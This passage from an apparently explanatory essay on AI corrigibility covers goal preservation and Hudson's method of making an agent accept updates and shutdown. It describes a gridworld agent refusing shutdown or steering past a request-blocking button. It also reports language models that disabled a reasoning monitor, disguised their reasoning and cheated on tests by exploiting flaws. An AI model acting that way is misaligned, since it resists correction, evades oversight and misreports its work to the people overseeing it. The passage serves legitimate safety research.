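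Other critics thought the argument would work only for an extremely short-sighted agent, because one that plans even two steps ahead will see that changing its goal now could lead it to take a worse second step. Southan replied that such an agent can also foresee that it will no longer have the goal, and conclude that failing at it then won't matter. A critic compared this to Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, which judges the future by the goals it will have then. But a hedonistic agent wants to switch to an easier goal, while Southan claims only that switching wouldn't be irrational.

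Much of the dispute depends on what it means to have a goal. One critic thought that an agent that doesn't mind whether its goal is achieved hardly has a goal, like an employee who tells the boss he aims to finish a report but has no desire to. Southan agreed that this was the right place to challenge the argument. He also accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that developers might well build systems that protect their goals for other reasons.

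Gallow uses decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* and finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would have some bias towards preserving them. A bias is weaker than a requirement, so this is consistent with Southan and colleagues' conclusion, but it makes that conclusion less useful for predicting what an agent will do.

The timing argument doesn't justify deleting an override rule while an agent keeps its main goal. If the report writer still wants a good report and needs the outline check to produce one, deleting the check means giving up a necessary means to a goal it still has. Southan and colleagues' exception covers only an agent that abandons the report as well. To prevent an agent from abandoning both, a designer can't rely on its rationality alone and has to build it to judge changes to itself by its current goals.

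### Goals that accept updates

Such an agent will protect checks that serve its goal, but it has reason to resist any that could end or change that goal. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) describes a way to remove this resistance. Hudson calls a goal *corrigible* if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates sent through channels its designers chose. An update changes the agent's goal, and shutdown counts as an update.

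In Hudson's example, an agent has to reach a target on a grid. On the way it crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere on the grid prevents such requests. Suppose reaching the target earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes four steps and the route past the button takes six. The tile is two steps along the direct route and triggers a request half the time. The table shows the value of each choice under the original goal and under the new goal that Hudson's method creates.

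| Route | Response to a shutdown request | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Refuse | 6 | 6 |
| Direct | Accept | 2 | 6.1 |
| Past the button | Refuse | 4 | 4 |
| Past the button | Accept | 4 | 4.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent goes past the button, because 4 is more than 2. The designer could penalise pressing the button, but a capable agent may block requests in ways the designer hasn't thought of. If the designer instead offers a large reward for shutting down, the agent may keep returning to the tile until it triggers a request.

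Hudson's method has three steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost. It then has no reason to spend time or effort on blocking updates in other ways.
2. Give each action the value it would have under the original goal *if the agent refused all updates*, whether or not it actually refuses.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting updates, here 0.1, and reward the agent as soon as it chooses an action, before the action has any effect. The agent cares only about this immediate reward.

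The agent now does best by taking the direct route and accepting any request. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one. It can still plan for the distant future, because the value of each action includes its long-term consequences.

Hudson proves that this works for any *basic* goal, meaning one that doesn't value having a particular goal for its own sake. The new goal is corrigible, and until somebody requests an update, the agent does as well as it would have with the original goal. No other corrigible goal does better. The agent also has no incentive to stop people from interrupting it partway through an action. Because it receives its reward before the action takes effect, it can't increase that reward by tampering with its own goal.

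The proofs require that the designers can let the agent refuse without penalty and can distinguish their own channels from others. Blocking the channels in any other way must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or it might do so by chance. The claim about performance also requires that an action have the same effects whatever the agent's goal. Hudson expects that people would cooperate more willingly with a corrigible agent, so a breach of this condition would probably help.

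Hudson tested the method on two grids and on language models. On a grid with shutdown tiles, agents trained with the method usually behaved as intended. Agents trained in standard ways almost never did, even when Hudson rewarded them for updates or forced updates on them. In another test, agents picked fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update. The method again came closest to the intended behaviour, though a large reward for updates did about as well.

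Hudson gave the language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found plans to cheat. When Hudson told three models that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases on average. When Hudson described the new goal to them in the prompt, the figure fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated about 92% of the time, which is consistent with the method's design, since it is meant to make an agent accept correction without improving its original goal. Hudson changed only the instructions, so the experiment may mainly show that the models follow such a description. Hudson expects the method to work more reliably if applied during training, but hasn't tested this on language models.

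### Protecting an internal check

Hudson's method handles updates from outside the agent, whereas an override rule is part of the agent. A designer could combine them by splitting the report writer into a main process and a worker whose goal is to get the dataset. The main process would check the outline and, after the editor's cut, send the worker an update through a designated channel. If the designer had transformed the worker's goal, the worker would have no incentive to hide the cut or block the message. This would suit the previous section's arrangement, in which subgoals can be overridden and the main goal stays fixed.

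The check would have to run on the main process's time. The worker values each action as though it will refuse all updates, so it sees no use in a check that produces only updates. If each look at the outline took a minute of the worker's time, the worker would see deleting the check as an improvement because it would save that minute. Hudson describes a variant for cases where the original goal would favour accepting an update, but a worker that wants only the dataset gains nothing from being told to stop.

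The transformed goal also needs protection. Under Hudson's formula, the worker values the future as though it would pursue the original goal from then on. It therefore seems to have no reason to prefer keeping the new goal to returning to the original one, under which it would resist updates. Hudson addresses a closely related problem, in which a corrigible agent creates agents that are not corrigible. The solution is to penalise every action that creates such an agent and to let the first agent refuse updates to the others as well as to itself. A designer could penalise a return to the original goal as well. But this requires a list of penalised actions, and Hudson leaves open how to define them in general.

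Imperfect choices cause less trouble here than for Tětek and colleagues' agent. If the worker sometimes chooses an action worth 0.5 less than the best, a bonus of 0.1 won't reliably make it accept updates. The designer can raise the bonus to 1 without changing which route is best, since every route earns the same bonus. This protects the worker's response to an update, but the worker's estimates of the routes can still be wrong.

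The main process stores its own override rule and may be able to change it. Transforming its goal as well would stop it from resisting the editor, but would give it no extra reason to keep looking at the outline. That reason has to come from its goal of writing a good report, and a nearly optimal process can lose a rule whose benefits are far enough in the future. The designer could store the rule where the main process can't write to it, or have someone periodically compare it with the original. Hudson's method would help with the comparison, because a process with a corrigible goal has no incentive to stop the designer from restoring the rule through a designated channel.
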